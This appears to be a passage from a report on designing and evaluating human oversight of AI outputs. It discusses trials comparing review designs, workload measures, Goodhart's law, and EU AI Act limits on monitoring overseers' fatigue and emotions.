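A short trial can also underrate a good design. Reviewers might do badly in their first week of sample review because they haven't learned what the software tends to flag. Full review might look best that week, while everyone is still trying to read all 200 files.

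### What studies of oversight designs have measured

Few studies come close to this trial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The heart-recording trial by Schlicker and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned two designs and counted errors, but its participants judged only 40 recordings. Researchers who have studied the experience of oversight have not counted errors.

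*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes 2025 workshops in which 12 people with grading experience, in psychology or computer science, oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves but later decided this was impossible. Some then focused on answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others looked for students who had narrowly failed, or picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

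These strategies would catch different errors. Someone who checks only narrow fails can catch a student the AI marked too harshly but will miss one it passed by mistake. The workshop data don't show which strategy works best, because the researchers recorded people's approaches, feelings and needs but not how many marking errors they found.

The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Some removed the "accept" button for individual tests so that overseers would not feel obliged to rule on each one. This might reduce the workload, but it would also remove the record of which tests someone had checked, unless the software logged that separately. A time budget could also miss some of the workload, because some participants felt so responsible for the marks that they were willing to finish in the evening or at the weekend.

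Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors' oversight task was to read anonymised chats between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each tutor commented on at least five chats a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires about topics such as constant pressure and interference with home life. They did not measure vigilance or how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

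The tutors found the amount of work manageable but the task repetitive, and doubted that it achieved anything. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter chats, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions.

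Most tutors valued the filter, which let them pick the more interesting chats. That may have kept them motivated, but if dull chats contain as many mistakes as interesting ones, the filter could also leave more mistakes unread. Only a count of missed mistakes could show which effect was larger.

Tutors rated the task slightly less tolerable over time, even though they complained less about the load. Faas and colleagues suspect that the changes did not make the task interesting enough, and add that the tutors' other work was building up towards the end of the semester. They can't separate these explanations because all eight tutors got all the changes at once. Half of the tutors could have kept the old interface, but groups of four would have been too small to give a clear answer.

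The tutors also contradicted themselves and one another about what counted as a mistake. One realised that they had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone has to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision. The organisation has to make that decision before it starts a trial that compares error detection.

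### The case for measuring workload

Faas and colleagues think badly designed work can make oversight fail, as well as burden the people who do it. They cite research in which unmet psychological needs harmed job satisfaction, well-being and performance in the long term. If the same is true of oversight, a six-week trial could end before the hit rate falls, and overseers' ratings of their work might be the only warning.

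The overseers' health is also a reason in itself to include these measures. Detection scores alone would not have revealed the distress of the airport screeners who worked without breaks. If overseers catch as many errors under one design as under another, the employer should choose the design that is easier on its staff, but it has to ask them to find out which one that is.

The measures also add little to the cost of a trial that already has to find or plant errors.

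### When a score becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues warn of the danger of turning measures into targets, known as Goodhart's law. This danger is especially clear for workload, which is easy to manipulate. An insurer that had to keep its workload score low could cut the daily sample from 80 recommendations to 40, reducing the time needed from about three quarters of the shift to 38%. But if the smaller sample contained only 10 of every 20 errors and reviewers still caught 80% of the errors they saw, their hit rate would fall from 60% to 40%. Managers could also let staff know which answers they wanted on the questionnaire.

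Combining the scores would reward a design for reducing workload even when it catches fewer errors. Suppose the insurer rates each design by averaging its hit rate with 100 minus its workload score. The sample of 80, with a workload of 45, gets 57.5 points. The sample of 40, with a workload of 20, gets 60, although it catches a third fewer errors.

People may dislike the features that make them check an AI's answers properly. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research on "cognitive forcing", making people think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people rated it less favourably than interfaces that took less effort. An organisation that chose a design by staff ratings could therefore end up with one that leads staff to catch fewer errors.

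Keeping the scores separate solves both problems. A design should first have to meet a minimum standard for remaining errors and harm, and a low workload score should not make up for failing it. The organisation can then use workload to choose among the designs that pass, or to improve the one it chooses. Error detection scores can be gamed too, since a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The insurer can guard against that by counting the errors that reviewers introduce, but a workload questionnaire has no equivalent check.

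### Detecting fatigue and inferring emotion

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer can reuse monitoring data to evaluate overseers' performance. A camera that tracks a reviewer's eyes all day is much more intrusive than a questionnaire, and its legality in the EU depends partly on what the software infers.

The AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (*Article 5*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*), but the oversight duties are not yet in force. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, cites the imbalance of power between employers and staff and serious doubts about the science of reading emotions (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 44*).

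Fatigue falls outside the ban. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The ban would therefore probably not stop an insurer from using software that estimates a reviewer's sleepiness from blinks. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the ban may still be unlawful under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

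The insurer would break the law if it used the same camera to infer that a reviewer was frustrated. Frustration is also one of the six NASA-TLX scales, but reviewers report it themselves, so no AI infers it from their bodies. The European Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to systems that infer emotions from keystrokes, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the guidelines as exempting systems that infer emotions from data that isn't biometric, which might include the wording of a reviewer's notes.

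The line between fatigue and emotion is hard to apply to vigilance research. Fatigue can mean being unable to go on or no longer wanting to, and only the first is clearly a physical state. Recital 18 lists boredom neither as an emotion nor as a physical state, but neither list is exhaustive. A system that detects drooping eyelids seems legally safe, but one that claims to detect boredom or disengagement from the same eyes might not be.

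The safety exception might not help. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the medical and safety exception narrowly. It doesn't cover general well-being, so a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work remains banned. This partly answers the question that Langer and colleagues raised about fatigue as a symptom of depression, because it makes the system's purpose matter. An employer that used a fatigue detector to look for depressed staff would violate the ban.

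A comparison of designs can avoid most of these problems by using hourly hit rates, time budgets and short questionnaires, which don't require biometric data. The eye and brain measures have so far been too weak to add much.

### Measuring the design instead of the person

Scores for individuals also make it easier to blame them for an organisation's failures. If a reviewer misses a wrongful refusal, an insurer that tracks reviewers' alertness could point to that reviewer's low score that afternoon. The score wouldn't show that the insurer had given everyone almost twice as much work as they could do properly.

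One reply is that the trial should judge the design. Reviewers under full review have a time-budget ratio of 1.9 regardless of who they are, so the remedy is more staff or fewer cases. Some weaknesses don't come from any one person. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in a hiring case, they found that it could become unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible, a problem that measuring each overseer's alertness would not have revealed.

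The insurer could have outside researchers run the trial, store the answers under code numbers and report only group averages. If everyone works under both designs, the codes make it possible to compare each person's results. The insurer should also promise in writing not to use the data in appraisals or disciplinary cases, and delete individual records when the trial ends. People who trust that promise have less reason to give the answers their manager wants.

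Averages keep individual answers private only when groups are large enough. Seven of the eight tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues were men, so even an average broken down by gender would have revealed the one woman's answers. Averages can also hide that a design works for experienced reviewers but fails for new ones. With 40 reviewers, the insurer could report the two groups separately, but with eight, it couldn't check for this difference without breaking its promise.

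An employer also cannot always ignore what it learns about one person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is harmless if the software offers it privately to anyone who misses an error, but managers are likely to notice who gets retrained. An employer that wants to retrain individuals should therefore use a separate test. That test should include enough planted errors to be fair, and staff should know its rules in advance.

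The people whose cases overseers read also have an interest in privacy. The statistics students knew that tutors would read their chats, and they could refuse. The tutors did not see their names. But some tutors had shared interesting chats through private channels before the new interface gave them an official way to do so. Tutors also wanted more contact with the students, which Faas and colleagues point out would make individual students more visible.
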